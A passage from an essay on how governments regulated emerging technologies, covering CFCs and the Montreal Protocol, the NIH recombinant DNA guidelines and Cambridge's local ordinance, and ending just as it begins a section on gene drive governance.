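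Near the ground, almost nothing breaks CFCs down. That made them safe to use in refrigerators and spray cans, but it also lets them drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light, high in the ozone layer, splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone, and the product then reacts with a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

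The harm from CFCs lags far behind their emission. *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) explains that only about 1 per cent of the atmosphere rises high enough each year for much of its CFC content to break down. If all emissions of a gas stopped, the share left after *t* years would be e<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>, where *τ* is its atmospheric lifetime. The two most common CFCs have lifetimes of 52 and 102 years, so 38 and 61 per cent of them, respectively, would remain after 50 years. Emissions of ozone-depleting substances peaked in 1987, but *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Scientific Assessment Panel of the Montreal Protocol, 2022) projects that the chlorine and bromine that destroy ozone will not return to their 1980 level until around 2066.

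### The spray-can ban

American politicians had already heard about the ozone layer in the early 1970s, when scientists warned that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would damage it. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their calculation that CFCs would carry chlorine into the stratosphere. It got wide publicity only in September, when they presented it at a large chemistry conference (Haas 1992, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*). They told reporters that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They also called for a boycott and a ban on CFC hairsprays, deodorants and similar products.

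The skin-cancer figure gave CFCs a policy image that anyone who used spray deodorant could understand. The figure depended on a chain of estimates, from emissions to chlorine, from chlorine to ozone and from ultraviolet light to tumours, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Congress still began hearings before the end of the year. In November the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had forced EPA to act on leaded petrol, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban aerosol cans containing CFCs. Its evidence included a forecast by Michael McElroy of Harvard that the ozone layer would shrink by 10 per cent within 15 years, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975).

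The industry fought back with full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, and a trade journal suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). But the companies that made aerosol sprays had less at stake than the companies that made CFCs. In June 1975 SC Johnson, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays (NJIT, *Additional Dates of Interest*). Other brands followed and advertised against their rivals' CFC products.

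Much of the reduction therefore came before any federal ban. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC releases from aerosols fell 41 per cent, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Price contributed to the drop as well as the boycott, since sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. When CPSC and two other agencies proposed the ban in May 1977, EPA expected it to cost the aerosol industry $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, but to save consumers $58 million to $240 million a year.

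CPSC rejected the petition in July 1975 for lack of evidence, and a federal task force put off the decision until the National Academy of Sciences reported. In September 1976 the Academy confirmed the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EPA proposed a phase-out the following month anyway. CPSC then changed its mind, and on 17 March 1978 the agencies issued the ban, with exemptions for essential products such as asthma inhalers. EPA (1993) later calculated that the ban had cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95 per cent and eliminated nearly half of all American CFC consumption.

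Federal agencies could restrict CFC sprays without a new law about ozone. FDA already regulated about 85 per cent of the products that used CFCs as propellants. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a general law on chemicals that Congress had been considering since 1971, gave EPA broad authority over the rest. This fits the prediction, drawn from Kingdon, that a fast rule will rely on something drafted for another purpose. Opponents of CFC sprays could approach three federal agencies with the power to restrict them, while opponents of leaded petrol had waited almost half a century for one. A state issued the first binding rule, which is consistent with Baumgartner and Jones's argument about venues.

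### The quiet years

EPA had expected to decide in 1979 whether to control CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and other products, but no further limits followed for nearly a decade. Newspapers also lost interest. According to the official UN history, cited in Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, newspapers in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union printed very few stories about ozone depletion between 1977 and 1985. The New York Times printed about 20 in 1982, but in every other year of that period, ten leading newspapers combined printed fewer than that.

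Estimates of future ozone loss kept changing as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984. Some members of Congress used the 1982 report to argue against further rules. A reader who remembered McElroy's forecast of a 10 per cent loss within 15 years could reasonably have concluded that scientists had raised a false alarm.

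The spray-can ban had also weakened the case for a second step by making the problem look smaller. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market, said in 1986 that it had opposed further rules partly because total world production was not growing. But production had stalled largely because Americans had stopped using CFCs in sprays. CFCs were also harder to replace in their remaining uses, such as refrigeration, than in spray cans, which hand pumps could replace.

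DuPont did look for substitutes. It identified a promising coolant, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts its spending on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s at about $70 million. According to *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, the company started a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, in 1980 and suspended its research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Without government restrictions on CFCs, a substitute that cost several times as much would have had few buyers.

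The earlier burst of attention had left behind a law and continuing diplomatic work, much as Peters and Hogwood would expect. In 1977 Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to let EPA regulate, without proof, any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere" and so endanger health or welfare. Campaigners could use this law to put pressure on the agency, and Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a legal petition with compelling EPA to adopt an action plan on ozone while the science was still uncertain. UNEP adopted a plan for ozone research in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a treaty, and by 1983 negotiators had a specific proposal to control CFCs, as Andersen and Sarma (2002) record in their UN history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*.

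### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to research and to "appropriate" measures but set no limits on CFCs, because the two main groups of countries disagreed about what to restrict. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban CFC sprays, as several of them had done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it had adopted in 1980. The two groups did agree to keep negotiating and to try to finish a protocol with limits in 1987.

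Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica each October had fallen by about 30 per cent. No model had predicted the size or location of this loss. Japanese scientists had published low readings the year before without recognising what they meant. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, adds that programmers had set satellite computers to reject measurements that far below the modelled range. Farman held press conferences and blamed CFCs, although he could not yet prove it. In Knaggård's terms, he acted as a problem broker, which no one had done for the Japanese readings.

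The ozone hole is an awkward example of a focusing event, because the ozone had been thinning for years and only the discovery was sudden. The news also spread slowly. In a reading list from the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Case Studies in Earth & Environmental Science Journalism*, the earliest press article its compilers could find about the discovery appeared in the Economist in July 1985, and the New York Times article on the list is from November.

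Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer opened in December 1986, and 24 countries and the European Commission signed it on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers.

### Did the ozone hole cause the treaty?

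Popular histories usually say that the discovery of the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol. IISD describes the Protocol as "spurred on" by the hole, but it also lists the American aerosol ban among the responses to the discovery, although the ban came seven years earlier. In *Ozone Discourses*, Litfin (1994) emphasises the role of "knowledge brokers", experts who put scientific findings into a form that policymakers could use. She argues that the hole made their case for precaution more persuasive than computer models could, even though negotiators officially left the hole out of their calculations.

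Other accounts give the hole a smaller role. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, says most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the talks because it did not match the theory and might have had natural causes. He credits international scientific assessments and patient diplomacy. Haas credits an "epistemic community", a network of scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and influenced other governments mainly through the United States and DuPont. Edward Parson, who also wrote a history of the negotiations, gives most weight to the international assessment completed after Vienna. Benedick has an obvious interest in showing that diplomacy mattered, but the scientific record supports what he says about the hole. Douglass and colleagues write that researchers were still debating its cause in 1987, though they also call it "a vivid backdrop to the negotiations".

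The 1983 proposal to control CFCs, the international assessment that began in 1984, the Vienna Convention, and the plan to finish a protocol in 1987 all came before the Antarctic ozone hole was reported, so the hole cannot have caused them. Some agreement was therefore likely even without it.

The ozone hole could have influenced what happened next, but so could the new scientific assessment and renewed growth in CFC production. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, by then a coalition of about 500 companies, accepted international controls. The US government set out its position on 3 November. By then officials had the assessment, in which about 150 scientists had reviewed the evidence in nearly 1,100 pages. CFC production had begun to grow again by several per cent a year, which a volume from the National Academies Press describes as one of the main reasons for the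 renewed interest in regulation. All three came to officials' attention within about eighteen months, so we can't use the dates to separate their effects.

DuPont's change of position in 1986 is easier to explain by its commercial interests than by the ozone hole. In its statement that year, the company still pointed out that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that American producers expected stricter rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. Maxwell (1997) adds that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that a treaty promised a few producers a market for more profitable chemicals. Later prices suggest that these expectations were reasonable. Within a month of the first treaty limits, the price of CFCs rose by 30 per cent while the cost of making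 them stayed the same, according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News.

But DuPont had accepted only a cap on the growth of emissions, while the treaty cut production in half. DuPont's change of position helps explain why American industry did not block an agreement, but it explains much less about why the agreement was so strong. Part of the pressure for a stronger treaty came from Congress, where senators introduced bills in 1987 to restrict CFCs. When Senator John Chafee asked Benedick whether the bills had helped him in the talks, Benedick said yes. It also helped that in 1987 Britain rotated off the committee of three member states that drafted the European Community's positions, because the committee could then support tighter limits.

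Polling suggests that the ozone hole did not lead to the 1987 agreement mainly by frightening the public. In an American poll taken in December 1987 and January 1988, just after the signing, fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern about ozone depletion. It ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff. Popular Science's *The ozone hole is both an environmental success story and an enduring global threat* nevertheless credits the discovery with galvanising public opinion. The hole may still have alarmed the officials and scientists who negotiated the agreement.

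Proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole came after the 1987 agreement was signed. Two weeks after the signing, scientists on an Antarctic expedition announced the deepest seasonal ozone loss so far and high levels of chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and halons were responsible for the hole, and that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The same month, DuPont promised to stop making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer (Abbotts, 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*). The hole did not start the negotiations, though it probably made a 50 per cent cut easier to agree in 1987. It most clearly influenced the later decision to cut further.

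UNEP's negotiations were under way before the ozone hole was discovered, but substitutes for CFCs were less ready than the newsletter The Option Space suggests. It argues that the hole could serve as a warning shot only because institutions, solutions and political support were already in place. In 1987 an expert team convened by EPA estimated that alternative chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. A year later the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993. Governments had good reason to think substitutes were possible, but they signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone could buy enough of them. Litfin calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because many people believed that "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation".

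### A schedule that could change

The first limits were too weak to repair the ozone layer. Suppose the atmosphere holds as much CFC-12 as the world emits in 20 years. The gas has a lifetime of 102 years, so natural processes remove about a fifth (20/102) of a year's emissions annually. Emissions would have to fall by about 80 per cent just to stop the gas from accumulating. If they fell by half, the world would still add two and a half times as much each year as natural processes removed.

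The negotiators had prepared for this by making the limits easy to revise. Treaties usually change through amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them. Adding new chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, but the parties can change the size and timing of cuts for chemicals already listed through an "adjustment". Two-thirds of the parties must agree, and at first those in favor also had to account for at least half of total consumption. The new limits take effect six months after formal notification and bind every party, including those that voted against them.

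Standing panels of experts report on the science, the available technology and the costs, so the parties have a regular occasion to reconsider.

| Year of decision | Limit on the main CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Cut to 50% of 1986 levels by 1998 |
| 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

Even under the 1990 decisions, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have kept increasing over the long run. The Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel finds that projections first showed a decline with the 1992 measures. The list of controlled chemicals also grew from eight to more than 90. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch away from these chemicals, which made it easier for those countries to join. By 2022 emissions of ozone-depleting substances from human activities were almost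 80 per cent below their 1987 peak.

Companies influenced how quickly the limits tightened. Falkner argues that governments relied on producers and users to tell them what was technically possible, so each new substitute made a stricter limit easier to adopt. Once the treaty made clear that the CFC market would shrink, firms competed to develop substitutes. AT&T, for example, helped to develop a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit. HFCs, another group of substitutes, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties amended the Protocol to reduce them as well.

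CFCs were not correctable in the way Collingridge recommended, because the gas cannot be retrieved once it escapes. The negotiators instead made a rule they could revise, which let them act before they knew how large the cuts had to be. This worked only because the parties kept meeting and voting for further cuts.

### The five dates

| | Spray cans (US) | All main uses (international) |
|---|---|---|
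| First credible warning | June 1974 | June 1974 |
| Entry on the government agenda | Late 1974 | 1977 |
| First binding rule | March 1978 | September 1987 |
| Rule in force | October 1978 | January 1989; first CFC limits from July 1989 |
| Entrenchment | Never, for most products | Before 1974 |

The international agenda date is the most debatable, because UNEP's 1977 plan concerned research. Someone who counts only work on a treaty would choose 1981. The two columns differ in entrenchment, although both concern CFCs. CFC sprays were widespread by 1973, but manufacturers could replace them cheaply, while refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics factories already depended on CFCs when the danger was discovered. Rules took effect a little over four years after the warning for spray cans and fifteen years after it for the other uses. Both delays were far shorter than those for asbestos,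 climate change and leaded petrol.

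## Why was recombinant DNA governed by guidelines and not by a US law?

By June 1976, less than three years after the first public warning, the United States had national safety rules for recombinant DNA research, although there had been no accident and Congress had passed no law. Scientists who did the research gave that warning, and the agency that funded much of their work made following the rules a condition of its grants. The rules did not cover researchers without federal money. Congress tried and failed to close that gap in 1977 and 1978, so local councils were among the first to make rules that applied regardless of funding.

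To splice DNA, a researcher uses an enzyme such as EcoRI, which cuts the molecule wherever a particular short sequence occurs and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces with matching ends will join, even if they came from different organisms. The researcher usually inserts the chosen gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can carry, and puts the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium copies the new gene each time it divides. If it can express the gene, it makes the protein the gene encodes, such as insulin.

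The main source of worry was that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. A technician might swallow bacteria that carried a toxin gene, resistance to an antibiotic or part of a tumour virus, and the bacteria might then spread or pass the gene to other bacteria. Nobody knew how likely this was, because the experiments that might have answered the question were the ones that seemed dangerous.

### From a telephone call to federal rules

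In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975, reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

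The evidence of harm was thin. Several million people had received early polio vaccine containing SV40, and what scientists knew about them did not suggest any change in cancer rates. Meanwhile the technique was becoming much easier. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Mertz and a colleague discovered in 1972 that EcoRI left sticky ends, which made splicing simple. Mertz destroyed the hybrid molecules she made instead of putting them into bacteria.

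Others went ahead with different genes. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described his work with Stanley Cohen of Stanford at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings. They had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and grown the result in *E. coli*. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and Science published their letter that September. Boyer's demonstration of the new capability persuaded experts that a hypothetical danger had become a practical one.

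The Academy asked Berg to lead the study. In July 1974 his committee called on scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. NIH established the advisory committee on 7 October, according to its *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA*.

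About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that researchers should match their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The British biologist Sydney Brenner also persuaded them to consider "biological containment", which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

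On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen if an experiment hurt someone. One suggested that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The next morning they voted to resume most work under safeguards. Four or five people voted against, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 call to defer experiments.

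NIH's advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement almost immediately as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Writing the full guidelines took another sixteen months. Many people wrote letters about the committee's July 1975 draft, mostly to say it was too lax, so a new subcommittee rewrote it. The members then compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH announced the final guidelines on 23 June 1976.

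### What the guidelines required

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. They also graded bacteria by how poorly they survived outside the laboratory. In one weakened class, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the added gene alive in natural conditions. Because fewer cells of a weaker strain would survive an escape, NIH could accept such a strain in place of a more secure building. It banned some work altogether, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms.

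At first only researchers with NIH grants had to follow the guidelines. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that other federal agencies later agreed to impose the same conditions on the research they funded, and that most companies chose to follow them. The guidelines fell somewhere between soft law and regulation, because a professor who ignored them could lose a grant, but a company that paid for its own research risked no federal penalty.

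NIH acted on its threat to grants. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation in 1980, NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years. But NIH depended on someone reporting a violation. In 1977 a local resident complained that Charles Thomas of Harvard, a member of the original advisory committee, had worked above his laboratory's containment level. Official reports found that he had essentially followed the guidelines, although he lacked approval for the experiments.

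### Why NIH could act quickly

NIH was already paying many of the people whose conduct it wanted to change, an advantage that regulators of leaded petrol and CFCs lacked. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most money for the research was federal and that NIH and the National Science Foundation supplied the largest part. Officials could attach conditions to grants without a new statute.

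The researchers were also few enough to negotiate with one another. Berg chose the Asilomar guest list and could get much of the field into one room. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, responded to the 1974 letter by stopping some of his own experiments and sending colleagues a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter limits. A scientist who defied such a request would have faced the same colleagues as reviewers of his next paper or grant application.

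No large industry stood to lose sales. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech, the first prominent company based on the technique, in April 1976, two months before NIH issued the guidelines. Leaded petrol, by contrast, was already in general use when Patterson challenged the industry's account of its safety.

Part of the solution already existed, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. The National Cancer Institute had safety rules for tumour viruses, and the virus specialists at Asilomar recommended applying them to recombinant DNA, with some exceptions. But the scheme of matched physical and biological barriers was largely new. Its designers could work quickly because the people who had identified the problem also knew how to run the laboratories.

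### Cambridge takes up the issue

Asilomar made the danger look larger to people outside the field. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that newspapers that had mostly ignored recombinant DNA ran alarming headlines after the conference. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing two months after Asilomar. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private".

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the issue moved to city government. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and some of its own biologists objected. In June 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the dispute from a newspaper article. He had fought the university for years over land and parking. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci's hearings turned a question of national research policy into one of urban public health. Vellucci asked why such work belonged in one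 of the country's most densely populated cities, and recalled finding dead fish in the Charles River as a boy.

The new policy image had legal consequences because Massachusetts towns already had broad powers over anything that might injure public health. That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. Time described the moratorium as an agreement with Harvard and MIT to suspend P3 research, while Scheffler described it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work. A board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, then examined the risks.

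In February 1977 the council followed the board's advice and passed an ordinance allowing the research to resume. The ordinance required everyone in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, banned P4 experiments and created a municipal biohazards committee. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the city forbade work that was "legal by NIH" standards.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's argument about venues fits this history well. A body with no existing policy on gene splicing made a binding rule before Congress did, and saved time by borrowing most of it from NIH. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists local rules that followed in Berkeley, Emeryville, Amherst, Waltham and Princeton, as well as state laws in Maryland and New York.

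### Why the bills failed

Kennedy's first attempt, a bill to create a commission on biomedical research, passed the Senate in 1976 but died in the House. Spivak and colleagues count sixteen measures on recombinant DNA in the Congress of 1977–78, all with Democratic sponsors. Congress enacted none of them. Some would only have set up a study, while Kennedy's would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. His bill and a House bill, H.R. 11192, got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

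The sponsors of the bills largely agreed on the safety standards. In the memorandum *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman, a House subcommittee aide, explains that nobody in Congress proposed anything other than the NIH guidelines. It was harder to extend the guidelines to private companies, which did not apply for NIH grants, because a law had to specify who would inspect them and what would happen if they disobeyed. The 1977 bills covered this in great detail, and members overloaded them with amendments. H.R. 11192 was meant to be simpler. It would have applied the containment rules to everyone for two years, with inspections and a $5,000 civil penalty.

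The hardest question was whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Harvard, still angry about the Cambridge moratorium, wanted it to. With two other universities, it formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. Environmental groups and Kennedy wanted to keep local control. Harvard would accept a federal law that protected it from the city council, but some scientists, including Cohen, opposed any law, arguing that no hazard had appeared and that a new bureaucracy would slow research.

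Rivalry in Congress made a compromise harder to reach. Four committees held hearings in 1977. In the House, Paul Rogers chaired the health subcommittee and Harley Staggers chaired the full committee. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 report in Harvard's student newspaper, describes how Harvard withdrew its support for Rogers's bill after an amendment weakened the bill's override clause. Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write another bill. Rogers produced his own alternative, with a strong override clause, and persuaded Staggers to accept it. The two chairmen now agreed, but their position was further from that of Kennedy, who was reportedly losing interest in legislation.

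Meanwhile, the research was looking less dangerous. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* in most laboratories, was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Curtiss, who had wanted tighter limits in 1974, reached a similar view. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria would usually fail to make working proteins from those genes.

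NIH proposed looser guidelines in September 1977 and again in July 1978, while the bills were pending. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth called the change a political move to soften the standards before a law fixed them. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals predated the bills then before Congress. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, objected that NIH had no programme to measure the risk. The critics had a point, because much of the evidence was expert judgement about one strain and not experiments on the feared combinations. Whatever NIH's motives were, the looser rules made a law seem less urgent.

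I think the lower estimates of risk prevented a law only because local control was also in dispute. According to Zimmerman's memorandum, Congress, the White House and NIH still agreed that the guidelines should cover private research. If the danger had continued to look serious, they would have had a strong reason to settle the override clause.

Officials also had an existing law that they might have used but chose not to. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary make rules to stop the spread of communicable disease, and the Environmental Defense Fund had suggested in 1976 applying it to recombinant DNA. In May 1978, Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked the secretary to consider this. Department lawyers had warned that doing so might exceed his authority, and others feared a precedent for regulating many other activities. By contrast, three agencies had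 been willing to stretch their general powers to cover the new danger from CFC sprays.

NIH issued weaker guidelines in December 1978, after the Congress that had considered the bills had ended. In July 1981 it exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies, from the guidelines. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

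### Foresight or overreaction?

Walters considers the episode a success. He estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed research by two or three years at most, and he thinks scientists earned public trust by speaking up before anyone was hurt. He was part of the system he praises, but his main argument is sound. Nobody in 1974 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, so the caution was not foolish just because the danger never appeared.

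Watson came to oppose the moratorium, calling it "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Fredrickson acknowledges that by restricting experiments, the precautions also made it harder to find out how large the risk was. A better design would have put risk-assessment experiments first. The 1976 guidelines also lacked a clear procedure for revision, unlike the Montreal Protocol, and NIH did not add one until 1978.

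Local rules did less damage to business than their opponents feared. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers chose Cambridge partly because the political dispute there was settled, while neighbouring towns might still ban the work. Its enquiries revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and the company helped write a replacement. Scheffler counts ninety communities with such rules by 2024 around Boston, now the world's densest biotechnology cluster. It is hard to argue that the rules prevented this growth, though this does not show that they caused it, since Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway.

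### What Asilomar left out

Another criticism concerns the questions the scientists chose to discuss. Baltimore opened Asilomar by setting aside the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of gene splicing in weapons. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who would control the research, but did not invite him. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces a public debate about human genetic engineering back to the 1960s, and many Americans saw the new experiments as part of it. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the conference, told Connecticut Public (2025) that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be".

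Commercial use was already closer than most participants knew. In 1973 Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, put frog DNA into bacteria. Berg's committee discussed the experiment as a reason for caution. Stanford's licensing manager read about it in a newspaper and decided to seek a patent. Cohen submitted the invention to the university in June 1974, and in July he signed the call to defer experiments. Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the moratorium. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. According to Yi, Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the safety talks.

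Stanford argued that it could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence of effective control in the race to clone insulin that followed. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the mistake. That episode is better evidence about NIH's guidelines than about patents, because the laboratory was at a university and Stanford did not receive its patent until 1980. The guidelines did influence Genentech, which built an artificial insulin gene partly to avoid the restrictions on natural human DNA.

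*Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes a "dark side" of the Asilomar meeting, and the "murder" in its title refers to weapons. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA in weapons, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, but it was secretly using genetic engineering in a weapons programme, which a rule attached to American research grants could not have stopped.

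The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since 150 biologists could settle containment levels in four days but not the ethics of human engineering. It also suited the biologists, because they could most easily claim authority on laboratory safety. Omitting commerce had the clearest practical downside, because companies remained outside the federal rules and Congress never brought them in.

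### The five dates

| | Federally funded research (US) | All laboratories in Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | June 1971, privately; September 1973, in public | The same |
| Entry on the government agenda | October 1974 | June 1976 |
| First binding rule | June 1976, as a condition of NIH grants | February 1977 |
| Rule in force | June 1976; interim rules from early 1975 | February 1977 |
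| Entrenchment | Early 1980s | Early 1980s |

No federal statute ever bound all American laboratories to rules on recombinant DNA, so the third and fourth dates would be blank under a strict definition of a national binding rule. If grant conditions count, the rules took effect five years after Pollack's call and several years before companies and universities came to depend on the technique.

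## What happens when debate starts before a technology is used, as with gene drives?

Nobody has released an engineered gene drive into the wild, but biologists have debated the idea since 2003, and members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have negotiated over it since 2016. Gene drives are at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is still easy to control but little is known about its effects. Governments have agreed on general conditions for a release, but campaigners and researchers disagree about what those conditions require and whether a release should ever happen.

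### How a gene drive spreads

An animal that inherits a gene from only one parent normally passes it to half its offspring. With a gene drive, more than 90 per cent can inherit it (GeneBites, *Decoding Life*, 2026). The usual design uses CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive carries the instructions for a cutting enzyme and a guide that leads the enzyme to the matching spot on the other chromosome of the pair. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive onto the cut chromosome. If this happens in the cells that make eggs and sperm, nearly all the eggs and sperm carry the drive.

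Let *q* be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in a population, and *c* the chance that the drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome. An animal with one copy then passes it to (1 + *c*)/2 of its offspring. If the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, its share in the next generation is

*q*′ = *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*).

For an ordinary gene *c* is 0, so the share does not change. Suppose instead that *c* is 0.9, so 95 per cent of offspring inherit the drive, and that scientists release enough animals to bring *q* to 1 per cent.

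| Generation | Ordinary gene | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

Mosquitoes that breed about once a month would complete the ten generations in less than a year. Real populations don't mix this evenly, and some animals will have or evolve DNA that the enzyme doesn't recognise, so the spread would be slower and might stop.

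A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. If each carrier leaves a fraction *s* fewer offspring, a rare drive multiplies by (1 + *c*)(1 − *s*) in each generation. With *c* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.4, the result is 1.14, so the drive still spreads. Natural selection would soon remove an ordinary gene that was this harmful. Researchers could therefore use a drive to spread infertility until a mosquito population collapses, or to spread a gene that stops mosquitoes from carrying the malaria parasite. Either kind of drive could cross a border, so one country's release might change its neighbours' wildlife.

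### From a proposal to a treaty

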